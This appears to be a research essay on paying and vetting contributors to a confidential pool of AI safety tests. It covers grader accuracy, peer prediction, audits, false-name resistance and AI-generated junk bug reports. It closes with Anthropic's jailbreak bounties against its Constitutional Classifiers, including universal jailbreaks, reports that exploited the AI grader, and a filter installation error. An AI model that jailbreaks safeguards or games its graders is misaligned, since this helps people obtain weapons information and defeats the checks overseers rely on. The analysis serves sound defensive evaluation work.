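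Some grading errors occur because the grader doesn't suit the task. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, which explains many of its misses, and it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. GPT-4o, given written criteria and a yes-or-no question, agreed most closely with the human labels, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. With responses scored from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3 per cent when only 5s did.

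Graders may also be weakest on the items a pool most needs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights test, one grader's safety filter blocked it from judging a disproportionate share of the answers that violated those rights.

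An operator can correct for known errors. If a grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe answers, a true failure rate α produces a measured rate of

sα + f(1 − α).

If s is 80 per cent and f is 5 per cent, a measured rate of 35 per cent means a true rate of 40 per cent. The operator can estimate s and f by having people label a sample. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) shows one way to do this. A second company's model regraded 250 answers, and a person labelled 185 without seeing the first grader's verdicts.

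The operator has to repeat this for each model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time and the grader is 80 per cent accurate on both, but it measures failure rates of 46 and 60 per cent because it makes different kinds of error on each model.

### What needs an expert

People have to judge whether a contribution is realistic, and they need relevant background knowledge to do so. The annotator in the study by Wan and colleagues could tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A pool covering medicine, chemistry and finance therefore needs reviewers from all those fields.

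To save human reviewers' time, the operator could send them only the cases where the grader is unsure. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used its grader to collect five judgements per answer. When these split, the grader's overall verdict agreed with a person's no better than chance. But the person also rejected 17 of 80 unanimous verdicts, so the operator should also audit a random sample of the cases where the grader seems sure.

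Originality is harder to check because a search can find close copies only in the pool and in public datasets, not in a private collection or a closed forum. Inspecting a submission also can't reveal what the contributor held back.

### Paying for judgements that nobody can check

An operator that has no correct answers to check reviewers against could pay two reviewers whenever they agree on whether an item is realistic. If each reviewer independently judges 90 per cent of items correctly, they will agree on 82 per cent. But they could agree on every item, without doing any work, by always answering yes, even if half the items are unrealistic.

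Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that use one person's report to assess another's. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, pay each person for the mutual information between the two reports, meaning how much one report reveals about the other. One of their measures is

Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|,

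where P(x, y) is the probability that the first reviewer reports x and the second reports y. The product P(x)P(y) is what that probability would be if the reports were unrelated.

In the example, honest reviewers both say yes 41 per cent of the time, both say no 41 per cent of the time, and disagree in each direction 9 per cent of the time. If their reports were unrelated, each of these four combinations would occur 25 per cent of the time. Each actual figure differs from that by 16 percentage points, so the measure is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. It drops to 0.32 if one reviewer guesses on half the items, and to zero if one always answers yes, because a constant answer gives no information about the item.

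Nobody can add information by distorting their own report, so honesty is a dominant strategy when there are many questions. Reviewers could still earn the same by swapping the meanings of yes and no, but they would have to coordinate.

The operator has to estimate these probabilities from the reports, which requires several similar questions. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) proves that with three or fewer shared questions, every fixed-sample rule of this kind pays zero on average. Four are enough for yes-or-no answers, and more make the payments less erratic. Before anyone answers, the same probabilities must also apply to every question. Recent extensions such as *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) keep this assumption, which is doubtful when one item concerns chemistry and the next self-harm.

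Reviewers can also agree because they all judge by the same superficial feature. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading each other's essays, who could all grade by length or number of spelling mistakes. This takes little effort and produces excellent agreement. Reviewers of test items could likewise judge prompts by how alarming they sound. Gao and colleagues prove that, without some access to correct answers, no general mechanism can guarantee that careful, honest reviewing earns the highest reward.

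Participants reported honestly in several experiments with mechanisms for eliciting information without verification, but colluded in another. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) say that organisations seldom use these mechanisms, partly because participants can earn as much in dishonest equilibria as in honest ones.

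### Checking one contributor against another

The same idea can discourage contributors from inventing data. In *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025) design a market in which buyers want to estimate an unknown average. The data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known variance σ². A broker knows what each contributor spends per data point, but contributors can make up points for free.

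The market works as follows:

1. The broker calculates the number of points, N, that would maximise the value to buyers minus the cost, if the cheapest contributor collected them all.
2. It asks the cheapest contributor for N − 1 points and the second-cheapest for one.
3. Both contributors submit their data, and the broker compares the two averages.
4. The broker sells the data and pays each contributor a fixed amount minus a penalty proportional to the squared gap between the averages.

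If contributor i has a cost of cᵢ per point and the broker requests Nᵢ points, the penalty is

(cᵢNᵢ² / σ²) × gap².

An average of fewer points is less accurate, so collecting less widens the expected gap. Suppose the cheapest contributor spends $1 per point and the broker requests 100. Collecting 50 would save $50 but raise the expected penalty by $100. Collecting 200 would lower the expected penalty by $50 but cost another $100. Inventing the missing points doesn't help, because the contributor doesn't know the true average. Following the broker's instructions is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning no contributor can expect to gain by deviating if the others comply. The fixed payment is large enough that an honest contributor recovers its costs on average and earns a share of the surplus.

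One checking point is enough on average, but it makes individual payments very unpredictable. For those 100 points, which cost $100 to collect, the expected penalty is $10,100, with a standard deviation of about $14,300. The fixed payment offsets the average penalty, but an honest contributor would still owe the broker money about 31 per cent of the time, leaving aside the contributor's share of the surplus. Chen and colleagues allow negative payments, but few independent testers could accept them. Ten checking points would reduce the expected penalty to $1,100.

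Two impossibility results limit what any such market can achieve. First, if a mechanism gives every contributor a dominant strategy, nobody collects any data. A dominant strategy must be best even when the others collect nothing, and in that case a contributor can invent its data because nobody else has real data that could contradict it.

Second, in any Nash equilibrium with honest reporting, welfare falls short of the ideal by at least c₂ − c₁, the difference between the two lowest costs per point. The ideal plan gives all the work to the contributor with the lowest cost, but that contributor will report honestly only if someone else collects at least one point. The market described above falls short by exactly this amount, so no other mechanism can do better.

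In the running example, B makes rare tests for $90 and A for $180. Replacing one of B's three rare tests with one from A would cost $90 more and cut the surplus from $620 to $530. The extra $90 might be worth paying to keep B honest, but A's test would reveal little about B's other two. In the data market, by contrast, every point measures the same unknown number. Chen and colleagues expect the second contributor to need more points when there are more unknowns, and a varied set of safety tests can't be reduced to a short list of unknowns. They also assume that the broker knows everybody's costs, but a pool's operator usually doesn't know them.

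### Dropping the normal distribution

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to data of any shape. It adapts the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

To assess one contributor, the operator picks a random value from the other contributors' data and calculates what share of the rest of that data is at or below it. The operator then uses the contributor's submission to predict that share. The penalty is the squared error, so predicting 50 per cent when the actual share is 60 per cent gives a penalty of 0.01. Honest data gives the best prediction, and submitting more of it improves the prediction. For text and images, the operator first converts each item into numerical features, such as those in an embedding, then repeats the calculation for each feature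 and averages the penalties.

In a simulation with yes-or-no data, contributors could reduce their penalties under three simpler tests by adding invented data, but not under this one. One of the simpler tests compared averages, as the data market does. In an experiment with real text, one contributor had 500 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and added 500 invented by a small language model. Its average penalty under this test rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. The simpler tests also detected this fabrication.

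The mechanism still assumes that all contributors draw from one common distribution and that the others are honest. Honesty is an exact equilibrium only if the operator also knows in advance how likely each possible distribution is, which is hardly realistic for text. A second version doesn't need this knowledge, but it makes honesty only an approximate equilibrium. A dishonest contributor can gain at most a small amount, and this limit shrinks as the amount of data grows. However, the limit is always at least as large as the total penalty an honest contributor expects, so it doesn't rule out a fabrication that escapes the penalty. The operator also has to choose the features, and no choice is best for every purpose.

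### When a rare find looks like a fake

Peer comparison is hard to use for a diverse pool mainly because it assumes a common distribution. These mechanisms treat a submission that differs from the rest as suspect, but the operator wants contributors to find material that nobody else has found.

Suppose all of B's items score higher on some feature than everyone else's. If the operator uses B's items alone to predict where the others' data lie, the penalty on that feature averages one third. An honest contributor with 500 typical items would have an average penalty of about 0.0003, so B's would be about a thousand times as large, although B has done nothing wrong. The safest way to avoid a penalty is to submit ordinary items, perhaps with help from a language model. An operator that also paid for novelty would be rewarding contributors for the same distance from others' data that it penalizes.

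Peer comparison is more promising for judgements about items than for the items themselves. Several reviewers can assess the same test, so the operator can compare their reports even if only one contributor could have written it. The other options are to create some overlap between contributors, to audit, or to wait until it is clear how useful an item is.

### Planned overlap and random audits

With planned overlap, the operator asks two contributors, A and B, to search the same narrow area without telling them that their work overlaps. If B reports a weakness there that A can't reproduce with similar effort, the operator has reason to investigate, but A may just lack B's skill. If A reproduces it, the pool gets a second copy that is worth almost nothing. The check then costs A's full $180 instead of $90, and the surplus drops to $440. A mutual-information payment would need at least four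 shared tasks, and A's share of those would cost $720, more than the entire surplus. Overlap is affordable for common tests, which are cheap and which many people can make, but it is least needed for those tests.

The operator could instead have a trusted expert audit a random sample of items. Gao and colleagues compare two ways to pay graders when only a limited number of such checks are possible. One pays a fixed amount for unchecked work, and the other uses peer prediction to set the payment. They prove that the fixed payment needs fewer checks than all the suitable peer-prediction mechanisms they knew of. It also makes honesty a dominant strategy, because a grader's pay doesn't depend on what other graders do.

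The number of audits depends on what a cheat can lose. Suppose B earns w per rare test, and a fake that would pass the automated checks costs nothing to make. The operator audits each test with probability p, and B loses its pay and a deposit D for each fake that an audit exposes. B does best to make real tests if

p(w + D) ≥ $90.

Under the VCG mechanism, B earned $380 for three rare tests, or about $127 each. With no deposit, the operator would have to audit at least 71 per cent of them. To audit only 10 per cent, it would have to require a deposit of about $773 per test, more than twice what B earns from all three. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that in data labelling, too, a few checks can be effective if penalties are harsh, but that in most applications pay can't go below zero.

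The operator could instead withhold B's pay for the whole batch if one test fails an audit. It would then need to audit one randomly chosen test in about 71 per cent of batches, or 24 per cent of all tests. But this makes the auditor's mistakes expensive for an honest B, which loses about $27 of its $110 profit on average if the auditor wrongly rejects one genuine test in ten.

Xu and colleagues also qualify the case against peer prediction. They cite simulations in which it motivated workers about as well as checking 20 per cent of tasks, provided the workers were already making a reasonable effort. Using it could save a lot on routine grading, where many people answer similar questions. Audits have an advantage for rare tests because the expert judges the item itself, whether or not it resembles anything else. But the operator has to find an expert who understands the item, and sometimes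 the contributor may be the only one.

### Reviewer scores

PeerBench, the prototype for pooling secret tests, randomly assigns at least three reviewers to score each test from −1 to 2. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to reviewers with a better reputation. A reviewer's reputation is the correlation between their scores and the final averages. Reviewers, like contributors, put down collateral, which they can lose for misconduct or for persistently disagreeing with the consensus.

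Contributors also make a cryptographic commitment to each test when they submit it, so they can't change it later. Reviewers see random portions of live tests as images, which makes copying harder. Once a test is retired and made public, anyone can report copied or faulty material. These reports could catch copied items that the reviewers missed, but publishing retired tests from a safety pool would also mean publishing working attacks, so the operator might have to limit access to vetted researchers.

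The review process gives people a reason to conform. Reviewers can see the scores others have already given, so a late reviewer can copy the average and gain reputation without reading the test. A chemist who correctly recognises a danger that two other reviewers missed would lose reputation, and might lose collateral if this happened often. Hiding scores until everyone has finished would stop the copying. Comparing chemists only with other chemists would help with the second problem, if the pool has enough of them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate language models, also finds that its guarantee of honesty requires a large group when participants start with different beliefs.

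PeerBench also weights each test partly by its contributor's record:

0.7 × quality + 0.3 × reputation,

with reputation on a scale that stops at 2. A contributor with the highest reputation gets a weight of 0.6 for a test that reviewers score at zero. A newcomer with no reputation would need a score of about 0.86 to match that. If the operator based payments on this weight, established contributors could earn money from poor tests, while an outsider with an unusual discovery would start at a disadvantage.

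Reviews are also expensive. Even at $20 each, three reviews of each of the six tests in the best plan would cost $360, as much as making the tests. The surplus would drop from $620 to $260. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers will need money or platform credits to keep taking part.

Labs also have reason to be wary of schemes that compare submissions, because a payment that depends on another contributor's report can reveal something about that report. Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2018), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, study this problem in surveys on sensitive subjects. They base payments on totals with random noise added, so that nobody can infer much about any one person. But if the harm that disclosure might do to people has no upper limit, no finite payment will get everybody to take part.

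### Paying later

The operator can also withhold part of the payment until better evidence is available. It could pay the rest if the item exposes a failure in a model released later, or if a lab confirms that it fixed something because of the item. The operator can check the first condition itself, but the second depends on labs reporting honestly. Using later models also prevents contributors from choosing items to favour or harm a particular model, because they have to submit the items before that model exists.

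Delaying part of the payment makes a test more expensive for the operator. Suppose the operator withholds $60 of B's pay for a year, and only half of all good tests meet the condition for receiving it. The operator would have to promise $120 to give B the same expected payment, or $132 if B wanted 10 per cent for the delay. B also has to cover its costs in the meantime, which may be easy for a firm but not for an independent tester. The payment depends heavily on chance, because a good test earns nothing extra if developers happen to fix the weakness for another reason before the next release.

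Unlike the other checks, a delayed bonus gives contributors a direct reason to submit their best material. They expect to earn more from their strongest items than from their weakest, and an item saved for next year may have lost its value by then. But contributors may get better offers elsewhere. If a lab will pay $500 for exclusive use of a rare test and the pool offers $200 in total, the contributor will sell the test to the lab and give the pool something else.

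## Preventing payment for false identities, split submissions and junk

A contributor can also use a second account to collect more than its genuine tests are worth. Suppose the operator pays $31 for each common test and, to avoid duplicates, accepts at most three from each contributor. Contributor A sells three, opens a second account and sells three more. The operator pays another $93 for tests worth $35 in total.

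False identities are only one way to raise pay without adding much to the pool. Contributors can also split one finding into many items, for instance by submitting the film-villain prompt once for each of fifty subjects. They can change a few words in someone else's item, or keep rewording and resubmitting a worthless one until a noisy check accepts it. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of getting paid.

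### Which payment rules reward these tricks

Zanolini and Le compare payment rules for open contests in which people take turns improving a public score. In their example, Carol raises the score from 0 to 4. Alice then raises it to 9, and again to 14.

| Rule | Alice's honest pay | Trick | Alice's pay after the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 for whoever made the last improvement | $1,000 | Somebody copies her work and adds 0.01 | $0 |
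| $600 and $400 for the two largest total gains | $600 | She submits her steps under two names | $1,000 |
| $600 shared equally by everyone who gains at least 3 | $300 | She submits her steps under two names | $400 |
| $100 per point plus $50 per step | $1,100 | She cuts one step in two | $1,150 |
| $100 per point | $1,000 | Any of these | $1,000 |

Under the ranked prizes, Alice's total gain of 10 beats Carol's 4. If Alice divides it between two names, each has a gain of 5 and still beats Carol, so Carol loses her $400. The third rule is a kind of raffle in which every qualifying name gets an equal share, so Alice's second name cuts Carol's share from $300 to $200.

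The last rule resists all these tricks because it pays only for the rise in the score. A copier who adds 0.01 earns $1, and Alice keeps her $1,000. The price per point doesn't have to be constant. The sponsor can fix any rising price curve Φ in advance and pay

Φ(b) − Φ(a)

for raising the score from a to b. Alice's two steps then earn

[Φ(9) − Φ(4)] + [Φ(14) − Φ(9)] = Φ(14) − Φ(4),

which is what a single step from 4 to 14 would earn. Abernethy and Frongillo proposed this rule for machine-learning contests in 2011, borrowing it from prediction markets.

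Zanolini and Le prove that if scores are exact and pay depends only on where each step starts and ends, a price curve is the only kind of rule that resists both splitting and merging. If neither trick changes the total, the pay for going from a to b must equal the pay for going from the starting score to b, minus the pay for going from the starting score to a. Pay is therefore the difference between two points on a price curve. Paying the square of each gain would give 100 for one step of 10 but only 10 for ten steps of 1, so people would merge their steps.

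Total spending depends only on the final score, so a payment curve with a ceiling caps it. But the shape of the curve greatly affects who earns the money. In a contest to train a language model faster, a fixed price per second saved would have given the first 10 of 91 recorded steps 85 per cent of the budget, compared with 43 per cent under a fixed price for each 1 per cent cut from the previous time.

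Real prize schedules have the weaknesses in the table. The Quantum-Safe Bitcoin challenge, which closed in October 2026, offered $20,000 through ranked prizes in two periods and an equal-share raffle. Zanolini and Le applied this schedule to the 44 improvements recorded on one of its two tracks. The winner of the second period would have received $9,600 instead of $6,000 by dividing their work between two names and taking first and second prize. Zanolini and Le don't suggest that anybody did this, and in the real ranking, which combined both tracks, the same solver came second. Under the price-curve rule, the solver would have gained nothing by using a second name.

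### Paying for luck

These results assume exact scores. When measurements are noisy, a contributor can submit something useless and hope for a lucky result. Zanolini and Le renamed a variable in the code for training a small language model and changed nothing else. A check that compared one run of the new code with one run of the old accepted the change 8 times out of 20. At one price they considered, those eight acceptances would have earned $8,480.

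If measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, a rule that never takes money back provably either pays useless submissions something on average or pays nobody. A useless change can, by luck, produce any set of measurements that a real improvement could, so a rule based on those measurements can't pay for real improvements without sometimes paying for useless changes.

Their remedy is to charge a fee for every submission, equal to what a useless one would earn on average. The operator also measures each accepted submission again before paying, because the runs that led to acceptance were probably lucky. The fee is then

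p × λ × s / √(2π),

where p is the chance of accepting a useless change, λ is the price per point, and s is the standard deviation of the new measurement.

In their simulation, p was 15.9 per cent and the fee was about $62. Someone who submitted 100 useless changes took an average of $6,172 from a $20,000 budget without the fee, and roughly broke even with it. If the operator had paid on the original lucky runs, the fee would have had to be about $236 at the same price.

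The fee works only if the people running the checks are honest, the errors behave as assumed, and no submission is noisier than the operator planned for. Contributors can break the last condition because they write the code. Useless changes that were twice as noisy as planned brought in $10,036 despite the fee. Honest contributors also pay the fee, which takes about $124 out of average earnings of $1,005. The fee doesn't cap spending, and the budget ran out in 35 per cent of the simulated contests.

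For a pool that pays $91 per accepted test and accepts 5 per cent of worthless items, the same reasoning gives a fee of $4.55. That fee is high enough only if no worthless item has more than a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, but an operator would probably measure the average chance. A grader's mistakes tend to follow patterns, so a contributor who finds a kind of harmless answer that it always flags can get paid every time. If the grader is public, the contributor can search for such answers before paying any fees.

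In ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to improve a quantum circuit, the test inputs depended on a number that contributors could change without changing the circuit, so they could search for a number that gave easy inputs. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 changed only this number. Zanolini and Le recommend drawing the inputs after submission. An operator of a test pool could likewise choose the models, settings and human audits for each item only after receiving it.

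### Using the rule in a pool of tests

The operator could apply the price-curve rule to a pool by paying for each item according to the coverage it adds. Suppose it pays half of each test's marginal value in the running example. The first, second and third common tests then earn $80, $40 and $20, and the first three rare ones earn $200, $100 and $50. A makes two common tests and B makes two rare ones. The operator pays $420, and the surplus is $600, close to the best possible $620 and far above the $160 achievable with a flat price. C could make a profit of at most $10, and only by supplying every test before the others did.

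A gains nothing from extra accounts here because the price depends on what the pool holds, not on who supplied it. A can still gain by being early. If A makes the first rare test before B does, A earns $20 from it, but the surplus drops to $510 because A's costs are higher than B's.

The rule stops contributors from gaining by dividing up a rise in the score, but not from gaining by inflating the score itself. In this example the score counts tests, so a contributor who cuts the first common test into two earns $120 instead of $80. The D-criterion, which measures how much the pool reveals about a model's weaknesses, has a similar problem. Its price for a new item already follows a price-curve rule, because it equals the rise in one overall score. At $100 per unit, a new item in a category that already holds one earns $69, but ten copies of it earn $240 in total, whether they are submitted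 together or separately, under one name or ten.

The operator therefore has to group near-copies before it calculates any payments. Under the Shapley value, A and B split the $160 for a common test equally if both submit it. If A submits it from two accounts, there are three equal claims, and A collects about $107 instead of $80. Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this problem for training data in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, and prove that no mechanism can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent gains from extra accounts.

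One proposal is to group similar items into clusters, keep a standard version of each, and calculate payments per cluster. In simulated attacks with copies and near-copies, using false names multiplied a contributor's pay by 1.74 under ordinary Shapley payments and by 0.96 under the cluster rule. However, the method depends on judging similarity correctly. The operator will merge different discoveries if the threshold is too loose, while a threshold that is too strict will leave fifty variants of one test, each with a different villain and subject, as fifty clusters. And if somebody divides unrelated items among several accounts, the items won't reveal their common owner, so the operator needs evidence about the accounts, such as identity documents or patterns of behaviour.

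A confidential pool also differs from the contests, in which Zanolini and Le assume that everyone can see the best solution so far and build on it. In a secret pool, copying somebody else's item is harder, but contributors can't check whether the operator paid them correctly. They can still learn what the pool holds by submitting variants and seeing which ones earn little. A fee per submission would make this probing more expensive, and telling contributors their pay only after a whole batch would make it harder.

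The rule also doesn't reward testers for inspiring others. If a tester discovers a new attack technique and ten others adapt it to new subjects, the discoverer earns only what the first item added. The operator could offer a bonus to anyone credited by later contributors, but people would then credit their own second accounts. Zanolini and Le show that if honest and fake credit look the same, a rule that neither rewards fake credit nor punishes honesty can pay no more for credit than lying costs.

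### Checking identities

The problem is easier for an operator that can verify people's identities, as Zanolini and Le acknowledge. The operator can then enforce limits per contributor, make bans last, and stop one person from taking two ranked prizes. In the example with three copies of the same test, A's extra account brings in about $27, so it would be unprofitable if the false identity cost more than that.

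Bug bounty platforms have been moving towards identity checks. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, tried banning people who sent in AI-written reports, but they could open a new account the next day, according to LWN. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for other firms, saw people use several accounts to evade enforcement and spread out their submissions. In May 2026 it began to require identity verification for its managed, paying programmes. Newcomers can still build a record without verification in its disclosure programmes, which generally don't pay.

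Verification doesn't stop real people from colluding. In the Quantum-Safe Bitcoin data, two solvers who combined their work under one name could have gained up to $3,286 between them. A contributor could also pay a friend to register. The price-curve rule helps in both cases because it pays a group the same total however its members divide the work.

### When plausible submissions are cheap

With AI tools, writing a convincing submission now takes much less effort than checking one. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* reports that the company's review queue grew by 334 per cent in three weeks, almost entirely because of low-quality submissions. In March 2026, Google warned about reports of invented or unimportant flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product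 vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty. Google said it was receiving a rising number of automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

The curl bug bounty has the most detailed record. It began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15 per cent of reports were correct in earlier years, but fewer than 5 per cent were in 2025. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026 and explained why in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

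Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk had stopped by April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with the help of AI, and 15 to 16 per cent identified real vulnerabilities. The end of the rewards may have driven away people who sent junk, but AI tools were also improving. Many other open-source projects told him they saw the same trend. A ban on AI-written submissions would have excluded a lot of good work. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, HackerOne's chief executive also warned against dismissing such reports outright.

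Junk would also multiply a pool's review costs. If each submission gets three $20 reviews and 15 per cent of submissions are good, the operator spends $400 on reviews for every good one. If only 5 per cent are good, it spends $1,200, three times what the first rare test is worth. The operator can reduce this cost by running every submission automatically before review, which is harder to do with a written report of a software flaw. But AI-written variants of a known attack would pass that check, because they do make the model fail.

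### What barriers cost

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, by Oyama, Kamba and Ota, surveys the rules that programmes have introduced. Most platforms in the survey now make taking part harder in some way.

| Programme | Rule | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | One report per day until the first paid one | Newcomers with several finds |
| Cantina | Refundable deposit on some bounties | People short of cash |
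| Code4rena | Lower submission limits for people with a poor record | Newcomers and people with many rejections |
| Sherlock | No payout below a minimum number and share of valid reports | People with few finds |
| GitHub | Working demonstration of every flaw | People whose finds are hard to demonstrate safely |
| Node.js | No reports from people without a record on HackerOne | All newcomers |

The paper also models how such barriers affect a software vendor. Researchers and criminals race to find the same severe flaws. Researchers join only if their expected earnings cover the cost of the barrier, which criminals don't face because they never use the platform. The vendor pays for bounties, damage from attacks, and the review of reports, whose number increases with the researchers' total effort.

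In the main numerical example, a higher barrier reduces the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reviewing costs nothing, the vendor's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3, because criminals win more races. The barrier saves more as reviewing gets more expensive, and above a certain review cost it lowers the vendor's total cost. That threshold is higher for vendors with more to lose from an attack. A vendor that can freely adjust its bounty never benefits from the barrier in this example, because it can reduce the number of researchers by lowering the bounty instead.

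*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* gives a useful account of the harm that barriers do, but it can't settle whether they are worthwhile, because its model contains no junk reports and so omits the main benefit barriers are supposed to have. It does show that statistics per person can mislead operators. After the barrier goes up, each remaining researcher wins 2.3 per cent of the time, up from 1.7, even though the group finds less.

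An operator can instead compare what it saves on reviews with the value of the good tests it loses. In the running example, the first rare test adds $250 of surplus after subtracting its production cost and $60 for reviews. A barrier that drives it away is worthwhile only if it also keeps out at least five junk submissions. When 19 out of 20 submissions are junk, many barriers would meet that condition. However, the operator can count the submissions that stop coming but can't tell which of them would have been rare finds.

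### Fees, deposits and reputation

Fees are hardest on people who are unsure of their work. With the $4.55 fee, an expert whose items pass 80 per cent of the time pays about $6 per accepted test, and a newcomer whose items pass 20 per cent of the time pays about $23. If 30 per cent of worthless items passed the checks, the fee would have to be about $27. The expert would then pay $34 per accepted test and the newcomer $137, which is more than the $91 reward. Better checks therefore allow lower fees for newcomers.

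A refundable deposit is gentler than a fee if the operator can distinguish junk from honest mistakes. A deposit of about $4.80 is enough to replace the $4.55 fee if the operator keeps it whenever it rejects junk. Cantina refunds deposits for valid and out-of-scope reports but keeps them for low-effort or AI-generated ones. A test pool shouldn't keep a deposit just because a submission is AI-generated, since a contributor might use AI to find excellent tests. Contributors should also be able to appeal, because an operator that keeps the deposits has a reason to call honest mistakes junk.

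Stenberg decided against charging people to report flaws in curl because international payments and refunds create work, and because a charge would exclude some people who have found real flaws. An operator could waive the deposit for a tester if a university or an established contributor vouches for them.

Limits based on reputation slow newcomers down instead of charging them money. A limit of one submission a day doesn't hinder a chemist with a single unusual test, but it stops someone from sending in a thousand AI-written variants overnight. Requiring a minimum record before people can submit or get paid would shut out the same chemist. For a pool that needs rare material, a low starting limit is therefore much better than an entry requirement, but it works only if people can't open new accounts freely.

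Requiring proof that an item works also deters junk, but operators have to limit how much proof they ask for. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* describes a case in which reviewers refused to pay for reports of leaked private keys unless the reporter supplied proof that would have required an actual attack. A tester who shows that a model will start to explain how to make a weapon shouldn't have to extract the full instructions.

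None of these measures solves the problem of too many good submissions. In a later post, *The pressure*, Stenberg says that curl now receives more than one detailed security report a day and he spends almost all his time on them. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund through which software companies paid people for finding flaws in open-source projects, stopped taking submissions because AI-assisted discovery had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. A pool's operator can close categories that are full, but it also has to set aside money for reviewers before it invites more tests.

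## What bounties, prizes and per-item pay have delivered

AI labs and researchers already pay outsiders for material that resembles test items, but their rules are much simpler than a price curve or a menu of deals. Some offer a bounty for breaking a particular safeguard, some give prizes to the best entries, and some pay for every question they accept.

### Bounties for breaking one safeguard

In 2024, Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne to test filters meant to stop its model Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants tried to get Claude to answer ten questions, and each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many Claude answered. An answer counted if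 an AI grader judged that it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including professors, experienced contractors and newcomers. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants worked 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about working time.

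Most of that money went to partial successes, and some of these were weaker than they looked. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited the grader. Their answers earned points but were probably much less useful than an unprotected model's. One report seemed to succeed completely, but it had exposed an error in how Anthropic had installed the filters, which let some flagged text through. This was a valuable discovery, although the programme wasn't designed to find such errors.

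Anthropic later ran more rounds against newer filters, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Safeguard under test | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
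|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Four attacks got the first of these systems to answer all eight questions at half detail. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one attack did the same on the second system, after 100 hours. A $25,000 reward would be worth over $900 an hour for 27 hours of work and $250 an hour for 100, but only to the few people who succeed.

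Anthropic changed the rules for the last two systems, paying more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, and adding a 5 per cent bonus for each answer that contained at least 75 per cent of the detail in an unprotected model's answer. It also gave participants practice questions with their grading criteria, which improved the submissions.

Free access to the model was itself a reward. Anthropic initially gave participants credits to use its models but later replaced them with a dedicated connection, partly to prevent misuse. When counting queries, Cunningham and colleagues excluded participants whose requests the filters seldom blocked, because those participants might have joined for reasons other than red teaming. A pool that offers free model access would need similar controls.

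The bounty also missed some jailbreaks. No participant got the third system to answer all the questions in full detail, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. So if a bounty stops producing finds, an operator can't conclude that the system is safe or that a category of tests is complete.

### An open contest on a similar task

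In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past its filters for a week. The contest had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. The number who passed the first level was also 339, so the participant count probably leaves out people who tried and failed.

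Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anyone who took part before then did so without a prize on offer, and so resembled the low-cost searchers who make a large crowd worthwhile in the *Crowdsearch* model.

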